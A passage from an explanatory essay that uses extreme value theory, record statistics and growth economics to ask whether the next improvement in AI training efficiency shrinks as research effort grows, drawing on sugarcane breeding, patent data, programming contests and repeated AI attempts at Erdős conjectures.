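# Extreme value and record statistics for the best of many research draws

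## Setting up research as repeated draws

Extreme value theory is the branch of probability that deals with the largest or smallest of many random quantities. The related field of record statistics covers how often a series of random quantities reaches a new high, and by how much. Hydrologists and insurers use both for floods and storms. Economists have used them to model research since the 1970s, because much research consists of trying many things and keeping whichever works best. The same mathematics applies to the question of whether the largest improvement left to find in AI systems gets smaller as more researchers look for improvements. The answer depends on how quickly results become rarer as they get better.

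Suppose a thousand teams each try one change to the method for training an AI model. Most of the changes do nothing or make matters worse, but a few reduce the computing power needed to reach a given performance. The factor by which a change reduces it is that change's efficiency multiplier, so with a multiplier of 2, the same performance takes half as much computing power. The teams compare results, adopt the best change (say it has a multiplier of 3), and discard the other 999.

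Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, calls the same thing a "compute multiplier" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He reports that frontier companies frequently find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and every once in a while about 10. He gives no counts, so many different distributions would fit his description.

Real searches are messier than the example of the thousand teams. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent work for two days on training a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. Keeping only the best change makes sense when the changes are alternatives, such as two effective rules for adjusting a model's weights when a training run can use only one. When the changes add to each other, they are more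 like a pool of separate discoveries.

### Terms and symbols

A draw is one research attempt whose result has a quality or size taken at random from a distribution. N is the cumulative number of draws so far, which is not the number of researchers. A thousand teams that each try one change a month reach N = 12,000 in a year, and Karpathy's single agent reached 700 in a weekend's worth of time. The tail function, F̄(x), gives the probability that one draw exceeds x. The best draw, M_N, is the maximum of the first N draws. If the draws are independent, the best one stays at or below x only when every single draw does, so

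Pr(M_N ≤ x) = (1 − F̄(x))^N.

Suppose one change in a thousand has a multiplier above 3. The chance that all thousand teams fall short of that is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one team beats 3 is about 63%. A record is a draw that beats all earlier draws, and M_N increases only when a record occurs.

The important difference between distributions here is how fast F̄(x) falls as x grows. An exponential tail falls by the same factor with every equal step in x. A thin tail falls faster than that, and a heavy tail falls more slowly. The main heavy-tailed case is the power-law or Pareto tail, in which F̄(x) is proportional to x^−α. A smaller tail exponent α means a heavier tail. The table compares three distributions, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a draw above 10.

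| Tail | F̄(x) | Chance of a draw above 20 | Chance of a draw above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 10^(−0.03x²) | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10^27 |
| Exponential | 10^(−0.3x) | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Heavy (Pareto, α = 3) | x^−3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 27,000 |

The normal distribution has a thin tail. The lognormal, the distribution of a variable whose logarithm is normal, has a heavy tail, though lighter than any Pareto. The exponential deserves its own category because it marks the border between distributions where each new record tends to be a smaller step than the last and those where it tends to be a larger one. Terminology varies, and *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) calls the exponential thin-tailed.

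Three distributions can look alike for ordinary results and still differ by many orders of magnitude for extreme ones. This is a problem because researchers have most of their data on ordinary results. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* (AidanGoth, 2023) gives human height as an example. Height follows a normal curve only up to two or three standard deviations from the mean, so a forecast that assumes normality beyond that range underestimates the heights of the tallest people. The one-in-a-thousand point of a normal curve lies 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of a thousand draws tends to come from about where the normal curve stops fitting height.

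### Where the model comes from

The economists Evenson and Kislev modeled plant breeding research as repeated draws in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976). In each period, a scientist runs a number of trials and adopts the best result only if it beats the technique already in use. They took their inspiration from George Stigler's work on the economics of information and noted their model's similarity to Richard Nelson's work on research and development.

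Their evidence came from a sugarcane station in Barbados. Breeders there had been selecting seedlings from random crossings since 1880, and released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912. From 1914 to 1939 the same programme produced only two more important varieties and three minor ones. In 1929 the station began crossing plants deliberately for particular traits, and by 1939 the new programme had produced 14 commercially important varieties. It needed 1,800 seedlings per success for the first five and 2,700 for the next nine, while the old programme needed 13,000 per success over the same decade. The comparison between the two programmes is the persuasive one because the place and period are the same, though it covers only one crop on one island. Search within a single distribution got harder, and switching to a new distribution made it easy again for a while. Evenson and Kislev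 (2005) later applied the model to the new crop varieties of the Green Revolution.

Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) applied the idea to whole economies. Researchers sample possible production techniques, and each industry's productivity is that of the best technique found so far. Kortum wanted to explain why patent counts had stayed roughly flat for decades while research employment rose sharply. The working paper behind the article, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), treats an idea as patentable only if it beats every earlier idea for the same good. A patent is then a record in the statistical sense, and each new draw is less likely to set a record as draws accumulate. Steady productivity growth in his model requires a Pareto tail.

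Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, addressed where draws come from, which neither earlier account explained much. He modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as a breeding station crosses existing plants. His example, which *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* retells, was Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, in which Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of his apparatus before one worked. Weitzman concluded that the ability to process ideas into usable form limits growth more than the ability to generate them.

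Jones combined the two lines of work. If a recipe can include or leave out each of n ingredients, there are 2^n possible recipes, each of which is a draw. The 20 changes that Karpathy's agent found therefore allow just over a million combinations. Most combinations are worthless; Jones's example, which George Akerlof is said to have given in a seminar, is chicken ice cream. But Jones shows that even thin tails can sustain steady growth if researchers can evaluate a stock of recipes that grows this fast.

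### Four meanings of "the largest remaining improvement"

The best change the thousand teams found has a multiplier of 3, and the runner-up has 2.5. Suppose the next change to beat 3 will have a multiplier of 3.3, and physical limits rule out anything above 5.

The next improvement is the amount by which the next record will exceed the current best draw, here 0.3. Nobody knows it in advance, so the calculations use its expected value, the average of X − M_N over all possible draws X that exceed M_N.

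The lead is the gap between the best and second-best draws, here 0.5. In Kortum's model, the lead determines the price a patent holder can charge, because the owner of the next-best technique could undercut a higher price. When a draw sets a record, the lead equals its improvement over the previous record. After that, any draw that lands between the top two narrows the lead, until the next record resets it.

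A pool, by contrast, is a finite set of discoveries, each of which researchers can make only once. The largest remaining improvement is the biggest undiscovered item, which might have a multiplier of 1.8. That would be useless to the thousand teams, who keep only the best change and already have a multiplier of 3, but it would be the most valuable discovery left for someone who can stack changes, as Karpathy did.

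The last quantity is the distance to a ceiling, a finite upper limit that no draw can exceed. In the example, this distance is 5 − 3 = 2.

Further research cannot increase the distance to a fixed ceiling or the size of the largest undiscovered item in a pool. For both, the claim that "more researchers shrink what is left" is close to true by definition, and only the speed of shrinking is uncertain. The lead rises and falls. The expected next improvement can shrink, stay level or grow, depending on the tail of the distribution.

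An unbounded distribution, one with no ceiling, has no largest undiscovered improvement, because F̄(x) is above zero for every x. Under the Pareto tail with α = 3 from the table, for example, one draw in a million exceeds a multiplier of 100. A thousand teams will almost certainly not see such a draw, but in five million draws the chance that at least one exceeds 100 is over 99%. The same argument applies to multipliers of 1,000 or a million, given enough draws. The size of the next record can still shrink or grow, so for unbounded distributions the next improvement has to be used in place of the largest remaining one.

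The size of a record is also separate from how long it takes to arrive. A thousand extra teams may bring the next record forward by years without changing its size.

### Raw and logarithmic units

The 0.3 and 0.5 above are differences between multipliers. One could as well measure an improvement by its ratio or its logarithm, and the choice can reverse the answer. Suppose that efficiency multipliers follow a Pareto distribution, with F̄(x) = x^−α for x of 1 or more. The natural logarithm of a multiplier exceeds t exactly when the multiplier itself exceeds e^t, and the probability of that is

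(e^t)^−α = e^(−αt),

which is an exponential tail with rate α. The same data have a heavy tail in one unit and an exponential tail in the other. Kortum points out what follows for records. Only under an exponential distribution is the absolute size of the step independent of the level already reached, and only under a Pareto distribution is the percentage size independent of it.

If the best multiplier rises from 2 to 3 at one time and from 10 to 15 later, the later step can correctly be described as larger than the first, equal to it or smaller, depending on the scale. In raw units it is five times as large. In logarithms the two steps are equal, since both are gains of 50%. Measured by the share of the original compute that the method saves, the later step is much smaller. The first step raises the saving from 50% to 67%, and the second raises it from 90% to 93%. On that scale the distribution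 also has an upper limit of 100%.

The right unit depends on the purpose. Someone counting how many copies of a model a fixed budget can train should use raw multipliers. Logarithms look more natural for measuring how much better AI systems become. Amodei illustrates the effect of training budgets with a model that solves 20% of important coding tasks for $1 million, 40% for $10 million and 60% for $100 million, so each tenfold increase raises the score by 20 percentage points. He adds that companies put their efficiency savings into smarter models rather than keeping the money. If so, a multiplier acts like a larger budget, and equal percentage gains produce equal steps in performance. The figures are illustrative round numbers rather than measurements, though, and coding scores are only one way to measure performance.

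Taking logarithms can turn a heavy tail into a thin one, rather than into an exponential tail on the border between the two. Lognormal multipliers, for example, have a heavy tail in raw units and a thin tail in logarithms. Knowing that AI improvements have a heavy tail therefore helps little in predicting whether the next one will be smaller, unless we also know the unit of measurement.

### Assumptions

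The basic model rests on four assumptions, and later sections relax each of them.

Independence means that one team's result carries no information about another's. Teams that read the same papers and copy the same code will not be independent. Jones leaves open the case of recipes that share many ingredients, though he expects his results to hold if the correlation falls off quickly.

If the distribution is fixed, draws made next year have the same tail function as draws made today. Jones defends this assumption by taking the distribution to cover all possible technologies, past and future. On this view, the smartphone had to wait for the telephone, radio and semiconductors because they were among its ingredients, and the distribution never changed. That may be right for the complete set of technologies, but at any given date researchers can reach only part of it, and that part does change,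 as it did in Barbados. Evenson and Kislev allow for this in their model, where basic research can raise the mean of the distribution, widen it or open a new one. They give the example of the International Rice Research Institute, which widened the range available to breeders by collecting 15,000 rice varieties.

Exact evaluation means that researchers can see the true quality of every draw, so they always pick the best one. Evenson and Kislev mention that breeders usually repeat a trial several times because growing conditions vary, but they then ignore this variation. Training experiments have the same problem, since two runs with identical settings can end with different scores.

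No exhaustion means that a draw doesn't change the distribution, so finding one change with a multiplier of 3 does not make another less likely. Evenson and Kislev use "exhausted" in an economic sense, for technologies where the expected gain from one more trial no longer covers its cost. Cheaper experiments make such a technology worth researching again, and an agent that can run 700 experiments in two days may well make them cheaper. Lower costs would not help if researchers had already made every available discovery.

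## Calculating how the best result grows with the number of draws

Write F(x) for 1 − F̄(x), the probability that one draw stays at or below x. The formula for the best of N independent draws then shortens to

Pr(M_N ≤ x) = F(x)^N.

If n draws are independent and share the cumulative distribution function F, the best of them has the distribution function F(x)^n. The median of the best of 1,000 draws is therefore the x at which F(x)^1000 = 1/2. This gives F(x) ≈ 0.99931, so about one draw in 1,443 exceeds that median.

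That calculation does not depend on the shape of the distribution. The best of 1,000 draws has an even chance of beating the one-in-1,443 level whether the draws are heights, insurance claims or efficiency multipliers. The shape matters only in the next step, finding how large a one-in-1,443 result is.

### A theorem that holds for every tail

Jones builds a general theorem on this separation. F̄(M_N) is the probability that the next draw will beat the current best. For any continuous distribution whose tail function falls steadily, N times this probability converges to an exponential random variable with mean 1 as N grows:

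Pr(N·F̄(M_N) ≥ m) → e^(−m).

The proof uses the fact that F̄ falls as x rises. The inequality N·F̄(M_N) ≥ m is the same as F̄(M_N) ≥ m/N, so it holds exactly when M_N is at or below the level that a single draw exceeds with probability m/N. By the formula above, all N draws are at or below that level with probability (1 − m/N)^N, which tends to e^(−m) as N grows.

Jones explains in a set of slides why the theorem needs so few conditions. If we replace each draw X by F̄(X), the result is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever distribution X came from. The best draw becomes the smallest of N such numbers, which is typically about 1/N.

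The theorem also shows how much the best result varies by luck. With 90% probability, the best of 1,000 draws lies between the one-in-334 level and the one-in-19,500 level. For a standard normal distribution, those levels are 2.75 and 3.88. For a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and a minimum of 1, they are 18 and 140. Two laboratories that each make 1,000 draws from this Pareto distribution could easily get best results that differ by a factor of three or four, even if neither is better at research.

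### From the tail to a growth law

A quick estimate of the best of N draws is the level M that one draw in N exceeds on average, found by solving F̄(M) = 1/N.

For an exponential distribution with mean 1, e^(−M) = 1/N, so M = ln N. For a Pareto distribution with minimum 1, M^(−α) = 1/N, so M = N^(1/α). The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, has a very thin tail. In its simplest form F̄(x) = exp(−(e^x − 1)), so M = ln(1 + ln N), which grows like ln ln N. The normal distribution gives no exact formula for M, but its tail falls roughly like e^(−x²/2), so M is roughly √(2 ln N). The best lognormal draw is the exponential of the best normal draw, or roughly exp(σ√(2 ln N)), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm.

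The estimate is somewhat low, since the best draw exceeds it about 63% of the time. The expected value of the best draw is ln N + 0.58 in the exponential case and about 1.77 × √N in the Pareto case with α = 2. When α is 1 or less, the expected value is infinite, so one has to use the median instead.

The table gives the expected best draw. The normal row uses a standard deviation of 1, the lognormal row uses a standard deviation of 1 for the logarithm, and the other rows use the simple forms above.

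| Distribution | Growth law | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | ln ln N | 1.80 | 2.13 | 2.37 | 2.73 |
| Normal | √(2 ln N) | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 | 4.86 |
| Exponential | ln N | 5.19 | 7.49 | 9.79 | 14.39 |
| Lognormal | exp(√(2 ln N)) | 13.6 | 27.4 | 49.5 | 134 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | √N | 17.7 | 56.1 | 177 | 1,772 |

The levels in different rows depend on the units, so the useful comparison is along each row. Going from a thousand draws to a million raises the expected best by 28% for the Gompertz distribution, 50% for the normal and 92% for the exponential. It multiplies the lognormal best by about 5 and the Pareto best by 32. But at N = 100 the lognormal and Pareto values are close, so someone who had seen only a hundred draws could easily mistake one distribution for the other and be wrong by a factor of 13 about the best of a million.

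The growth laws describe how fast the best result grows but predict its actual value poorly. For 1,000 normal draws, √(2 ln N) is 3.72, while the expected maximum is 3.24. Jones also drops constants, writing the lognormal law as exp(√(ln N)). Dropping a constant inside an exponent makes a large difference. For a million draws, his version gives 41 and the version with √2 gives 192, while the true value is 134.

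For every distribution with a finite expected best, each additional draw raises that expected best by less than the one before, because a draw adds something only if it beats the current best, which never goes down. Under the Pareto distribution in the table, the draw after the thousandth adds 0.028 on average and the draw after the millionth adds 0.0009. The improvements themselves can still get larger, since the average gain per draw is the chance of an improvement multiplied by its expected size, and the chance can fall much faster than the size grows. Diminishing returns to research effort can therefore occur with any of the tails, so diminishing returns alone are not enough to conclude that more researchers make the next improvement smaller.

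### The three limit laws

Classical extreme value theory deals with a slightly different question, which is what distribution the best draw has after we adjust for growth. We write ε for the exponential variable in the theorem above. Three easy cases follow from that theorem.

For exponential draws, M_N − ln N tends to −ln ε, which has the Gumbel distribution. Under this distribution, the probability of a value at or below x is exp(−e^(−x)). For Pareto draws, M_N/N^(1/α) tends to ε^(−1/α), which has the Fréchet distribution, exp(−x^(−α)) for positive x. For draws spread evenly between 0 and 1, N(M_N − 1) tends to −ε. This has the bounded Weibull distribution, exp(−(−x)^a) for negative x, with a = 1. The Weibull distribution arises when the draws have certain kinds of upper limit.

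Suppose we subtract some number b_N from M_N and divide by some positive a_N, and the distribution of the result converges to one that is not a single point. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which several mathematicians developed between 1927 and 1943, the limit must be Gumbel, Fréchet or bounded Weibull, apart from a change of location and scale. The theorem is roughly the equivalent for maxima of the central limit theorem for averages, except that it does not guarantee that such a limit exists. In the log-Pareto distribution, for example, the logarithm of a draw follows a Pareto distribution, and no choice of a_N and b_N produces such a limit.

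The Fréchet class is heavy-tailed, but the Gumbel class includes both thin-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions. It contains the Gompertz, normal, exponential and lognormal distributions, which are four of the five rows in the table. It also contains the ordinary Weibull distribution, F̄(x) = exp(−x^β), which has no upper limit despite its name. Someone who knows only that AI improvements belong to the Gumbel class cannot tell whether a thousandfold increase in draws would raise the best result by a quarter or multiply it by five.

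### Steady growth from heavy and thin tails

Kortum and Jones disagree about which tail could produce the steady percentage growth of modern economies. In Kortum's model, the number of draws, N, grows exponentially because the number of researchers does. The best Pareto draw is proportional to N^(1/α), so its growth rate is that of N divided by α. If cumulative draws increase by 4% a year and α = 2, productivity grows by 2% a year indefinitely. With an exponential tail, the same 4% would add about 0.04 to the best draw each year, which is 0.4% growth when the best draw is 10 and 0.2% when it is 20.

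Jones keeps the thin tail and treats each of the 2^n recipes that can be made from n ingredients as a draw. Since ln(2^n) is about 0.69n, the best draw from an exponential tail is proportional to n. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 raises the number of recipes from about a million to about a trillion and doubles the best draw. If n grows by 2% a year, so does productivity. With a normal tail, the best draw is proportional to √n, so productivity grows by about 1% a year.

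Jones gives a general condition for steady growth, which some distributions in the Gumbel class don't meet. The percentage by which F̄(x) falls when x rises by 1% must itself increase like a power of x. It increases in proportion to x for the exponential and x² for the normal. For the lognormal it increases only like ln x, so growth keeps accelerating when the number of recipes grows as 2^n. For the Gompertz it increases exponentially, and the best draw rises by a fixed amount each year.

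A log-Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 would give steady growth with a constant number of researchers, which Kortum had thought impossible. Jones does not consider it realistic, partly because it implies far more inequality between firms than economists observe.

The combinatorial model's weak point is that someone has to evaluate all those recipes. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days. At that speed, testing every combination of 20 changes would take about eight years, and testing every combination of 30 would take more than 8,000. Jones replies that only good ideas may need much time, just as chess grandmasters find strong moves without examining every line of play. He also cites rising patent counts as evidence for his model over Kortum's. The chess argument works if researchers can reliably recognise bad combinations without running them. If they can't, N grows only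 as fast as the number of experiments, and with thin tails, percentage growth slows again unless the number of experiments grows explosively.

### More competitors in programming contests

The calculations so far assume that adding draws leaves the distribution unchanged, but people may behave differently when they have more rivals. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) tested whether they do in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, using data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Between 2001 and 2007, TopCoder held roughly weekly events in which programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. It split the entrants into virtual rooms of at most 20 people, who competed mainly against others in their room. An automated system scored each solution for correctness and speed.

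Every room in a division received the same problems, but the number of people per room varied for reasons unrelated to the problem. Entrants did not arrive in multiples of 20, and some who registered never turned up. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, adjusting for entrants' skill ratings. Their data covered 645 problems and 9,661 combinations of room and problem.

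Each additional competitor lowered the average score in a room by 4.6 points, from a mean of 283. The 90th percentile fell by 9.4 points and the median by 1.7, but the best score in the room fell by only 0.9, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues interpret this as two effects of similar size cancelling out. With more rivals, each competitor has a smaller chance of winning and so tries less hard, but there are also more draws.

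The effect of extra competitors depended on the type of problem. About half the problems belonged to a single domain, such as geometry or sorting, and had a standard solution method. For these, each extra competitor lowered the best score by 5.5 points. For problems that combined several domains, where scores varied more and the right approach was less obvious, the estimate was 7.7 points higher, a net gain of about 2.2 points. The model predicts a difference in this direction, because a wider distribution should make extra draws more valuable. However, extra competitors also lowered the average score less on these problems, by 5.8 points, so much of the difference may come from people keeping up their effort rather than from a better search.

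These results are weak evidence about the growth laws. In 99% of the sample, rooms had between 15 and 20 competitors, and going from 15 to 20 normal draws would raise the expected best by only 0.13 standard deviations even if nobody changed their effort. Each problem also had a maximum number of points, which limits how far the best score can rise. The study does show that one cannot multiply the number of researchers and assume that the tail function stays the same.

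*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier theoretical model in which every contestant tries less hard as the contest grows. In the corrected model, some highly expert contestants may try harder, because a larger field raises the performance they have to beat.

### Repeated attempts at open mathematics problems

AI systems with a fixed budget offer a cleaner test of repeated draws because they have no prize to give up on. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such a test, on 68 unsolved conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their difficulty and interest. To solve one, a system had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of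 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, usually with larger budgets and sometimes with a different setup. The number of conjectures it solved at least once rose from two to five. The total cost rose from about $20,000 to over $220,000, so the average cost per solved conjecture rose from about $10,000 to over $44,000.

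More attempts did find more, but the pattern doesn't look like independent draws with equal chances. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list how often each conjecture fell:

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

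Another 56 conjectures had between two and five attempts each, 172 in total, with no successes. If the 14 successes had been spread at random over the 68 conjectures, about 13 different ones would have been solved. Instead, ten of the successes were on two problems. If a problem has a one-in-three chance of success per attempt, a rough estimate based on one success in three attempts, then three attempts give a 70% chance of at least one success and ten give 98%. For a problem beyond the model's ability, further attempts add almost nothing. How much repetition helps therefore depends mostly on how many problems lie between these extremes, and five solved conjectures are too few to estimate that number.

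Larger budgets account for part of the increase from two to five. OpenAI had not yet published its prices when the benchmark ran, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered the model at an older model's lower prices. Failed attempts therefore used about $550 rather than $300. The model solved problem 1 in that first run for $405, but they excluded it from the official score because it exceeded the intended budget. Solving problem 571 cost $617, more than any first attempt had available. Problem 548, a conjecture about which trees a graph must contain, is the clearest evidence that repetition helps. GPT-6 Astra failed on it in the first run after spending about $550, then solved it in another attempt for $363, though the setup may have been different.

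Despite the 172 failures, another system might still solve some of the remaining conjectures. By October 29, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. A better system may have changed the distribution, as deliberate crossing did for the sugarcane breeders in Barbados, or OpenAI may have made many more attempts at each problem. Telling these explanations apart requires the number of failed attempts, which announcements of AI results in mathematics frequently leave out, as Adamczewski and Bloom note.

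## Calculating the size of the next improvement

An extra draw raises the expected best by the chance that it sets a record multiplied by the expected size of that record. Jones's theorem puts the chance at about 1/N for every tail. The size does depend on the tail, through a function called the mean excess:

e(u) = E[X − u | X exceeds u].

The mean excess e(u) is the average amount by which all possible draws above a level u exceed u. If the changes with a multiplier above 3 have an average multiplier of 3.3, then e(3) = 0.3. Insurers use the mean excess for contracts that pay only the part of a loss above an agreed amount. Engineers call it the mean residual life, because it gives the average remaining life of a component that has lasted until time u. Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, trace work on it back to 1960.

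The expected size of the next improvement is e(M_N). Researchers discard every new result that fails to beat M_N, so the first to succeed is a random draw from the part of the distribution above M_N. Its size doesn't depend on how many draws failed before it or how many people were making them. If the best multiplier so far is 3, the next record will beat it by 0.3 on average, whether a thousand teams find it next week or one team finds it in ten years. Extra researchers change the expected size of later improvements only by raising M_N.

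This assumes that results arrive one at a time. If three teams beat the old record on the same day, the company will adopt the best of the three results, and the improvement will on average be larger than e(M_N).

### The mean excess of each tail

For an exponential tail, F̄(x) = e^(−θx). The chance that a draw above u also exceeds u + t is

e^(−θ(u + t)) / e^(−θu) = e^(−θt).

The mean excess is 1/θ at every level u, so the next improvement has the same expected size after ten draws as after ten million.

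For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the same ratio is roughly e^(−ut/σ²) when u is large. The excess is then nearly exponential with rate u/σ², so e(u) is about σ²/u. Since the best of N draws is roughly σ√(2 ln N), the next improvement shrinks very slowly, like σ/√(2 ln N). Halving it requires quadrupling ln N, for example by going from a thousand draws to a trillion.

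The lognormal result follows from the normal one. If the logarithm of a draw is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the expected step in the logarithm is about σ²/ln u. A small step s in the logarithm is a step of about s × u in the draw itself, so e(u) is roughly σ²u/ln u. This grows with u but shrinks as a share of u.

For a Pareto tail, the chance that a draw above u also exceeds s times u is (su)^(−α)/u^(−α) = s^(−α), which again does not depend on u. The ratio of the new best to the old best has the same distribution at every level. Its average is α/(α − 1), so

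e(u) = u/(α − 1).

With α = 3, the next record is on average 50% better than the current best, and with α = 2 it is on average twice as good. A few very large steps pull these averages up. With α = 2, half of all records beat the previous one by less than 41%. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, but the median is still finite. With α = 1, half of all records are less than twice as good as the previous one.

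A mean excess that keeps rising does not prove that a tail is Pareto. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) notes that the lognormal mean excess also tends to infinity, and that only the Pareto family has a mean excess that rises in a straight line.

### The hazard rate

There is a general test for whether the next improvement shrinks. Let f(x) be the probability density of a draw. The hazard rate is

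h(x) = f(x)/F̄(x).

It measures how likely a draw that has reached x is to stop just there. *On ageing properties of lifetime distributions* (2021) uses it for the rate at which components of a given age fail. The chance that a draw above u also exceeds u + t is

exp(−∫ h(x) dx), with the integral running from u to u + t.

If h rises with x, its integral from u to u + t grows as u rises. A draw that beats the record is then less likely to beat it by t or more, for every t, so the mean excess falls. By the same argument, the expected size of the next improvement stays the same if h is constant and grows if h falls. Components that wear out also have a rising hazard rate, so older ones have less life left on average.

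The test works in one direction only, because the mean excess can fall without the hazard rate rising everywhere. Gupta and Bradley, in *On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate*, observe that one can write the hazard rate simply in terms of the mean excess and its derivative. The formula is h(u) = (1 + e′(u))/e(u), which rearranges to

e′(u) = h(u)e(u) − 1.

The expected next improvement therefore shrinks as the current best u rises exactly when the mean excess e(u) is below 1/h(u), where h(u) is the hazard rate. The hazard rate describes the distribution at u, while the mean excess depends on everything above u, a contrast that *Limiting Behaviour of the Mean Residual Life* credits to Muth (1977). So a small group of breakthroughs far above the current best can make the expected next improvement grow even while the hazard rate at the current best is rising.

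The expected next improvement can stay above a positive limit even when the hazard rate rises. Suppose each draw is the sum of two independent exponential gains with mean 1. Its hazard rate rises towards 1, and its mean excess over a current best of u is (2 + u)/(1 + u), which falls from 2 towards 1. The expected next improvement therefore stays above 1, however many researchers there are. *Consistency bands for the mean excess function* (2015) overstates the decline when it describes the mean excess of light-tailed distributions as decreasing to zero.

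### The elasticity and percentage improvements

To ask whether percentage improvements shrink, replace the hazard rate with the elasticity of the tail. This is the percentage fall in F̄(x) for a 1% rise in x, which Jones uses in his condition for steady growth:

η(x) = x·f(x)/F̄(x).

The chance that a draw above the current best, u, exceeds su is exp(−∫ η(x)/x dx), with the integral running from u to su. If η rises with x, this chance falls as u rises, so the expected next improvement shrinks as a share of u. If η is constant, the share stays constant as u rises.

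The table gives results for independent draws from a fixed distribution. The formulas are exact for the exponential and Pareto tails. For the other two tails, they are approximations for large x and u.

| Tail | Hazard rate | Expected next improvement | Elasticity | Improvement as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Rises, x/σ² | Shrinks, σ²/u | Rises, x²/σ² | Shrinks |
| Exponential | Constant, θ | Constant, 1/θ | Rises, θx | Shrinks |
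| Lognormal | Falls, ln x/(σ²x) | Grows, σ²u/ln u | Rises, ln x/σ² | Shrinks |
| Pareto, α > 1 | Falls, α/x | Grows, u/(α − 1) | Constant, α | Constant, 1/(α − 1) |

The last column is the same for three of the four tails because all three belong to the Gumbel class. Ghosh and Resnick show that e(u)/u tends to zero for every distribution in that class. Someone who knows only that a tail is in the Gumbel class can therefore tell that percentage improvements eventually become small, but not whether raw improvements do. If a distribution has a ceiling, the next improvement shrinks near it in both raw and percentage terms.

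Under a Pareto tail, adding researchers does not change the expected percentage improvement. It raises the current best, but the ratio of the next record to the current best has the same distribution as before. Kortum's proof that only a Pareto tail has this property starts from the requirement that F̄(xy) = F̄(x)F̄(y) for all x and y of at least 1, when the lowest possible draw is 1. Powers of x are the only continuous tail functions that satisfy this equation.

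Percentage improvements can also grow. The log-Pareto distribution's elasticity falls as x rises, so the expected step in the logarithm gets larger with each record. The distribution's mean excess in raw units is infinite.

### Evidence from economic growth

In Kortum's model, 1/α is the ratio of productivity growth to growth in cumulative research. Kortum reports that estimates of this ratio are generally below 0.1, which implies an α above 10. The average record would then beat the previous best by at most about 11%. These estimates cover industrial research in general, and the conversion to α is valid only if his model is right.

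Patent counts suggest that percentage improvements may have shrunk. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. Jones argues that if each patent still brought the same average percentage improvement, economic growth should have risen several-fold, but it did not. He also cites a text-based measure of breakthrough patents, which rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. On his account, the tail is thin and each new idea is only slightly better than the last.

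There are at least two other explanations. Legal changes may have led inventors to patent smaller ideas, as Jones acknowledges. The economy may also produce more kinds of goods than it used to. In Kortum's model, growth depends on the number of patents per type of good, so the total number of patents can rise without the size of each step changing. The patent data are therefore only weak evidence that percentage improvements have shrunk, and they don't show whether the steps have shrunk in raw units.

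### From a thousand draws to a million

Suppose N rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and the best draw is at the level that one draw in N exceeds on average. The normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential a mean of 1, and the Pareto a minimum of 1 and α = 2. The table adds the simple Gompertz distribution and a lognormal with σ = 1. Each cell gives the value at 1,000 draws, then at 1,000,000.

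| Distribution | Best draw | Expected next improvement | Share of the best draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 2.07 → 2.70 | 0.113 → 0.063 | 5.5% → 2.4% |
| Normal | 3.09 → 4.75 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 9.0% → 4.1% |
| Exponential | 6.91 → 13.8 | 1 → 1 | 14% → 7.2% |
| Lognormal | 22 → 116 | 8.2 → 27.8 | 37% → 24% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 31.6 → 1,000 | 31.6 → 1,000 | 100% → 100% |

Increasing the number of draws a thousandfold reduces the next improvement by only 30% under the normal distribution and by 44% under the Gompertz, which has a far thinner tail. So adding researchers can shrink the next improvement without having a large effect. Under the Pareto distribution, the next improvement becomes 32 times as large over the same range.

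Under the exponential and lognormal tails, the next improvement shrinks as a share of the best draw but not in absolute size.

Whether the next improvement grows or shrinks for the lognormal also depends on its spread. With σ = 1, the hazard rate falls at every level above 0.62, so the next improvement grows for almost the whole search. With σ = 0.2 and a median of 1, the hazard rate keeps rising until a level that only one draw in about 500,000 exceeds. The expected next improvement is 0.133 at the level one draw in ten exceeds, 0.108 at the one-in-a-thousand level and 0.105 at the one-in-a-million level. It therefore shrinks slightly over any number of draws that most research fields are likely to make, even though the lognormal is heavy-tailed by definition. The definition concerns only how the tail behaves at extremely high levels, which may be well beyond the best result anyone finds.

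### The expected gain from one extra draw

Given the current best, one more draw raises it on average by

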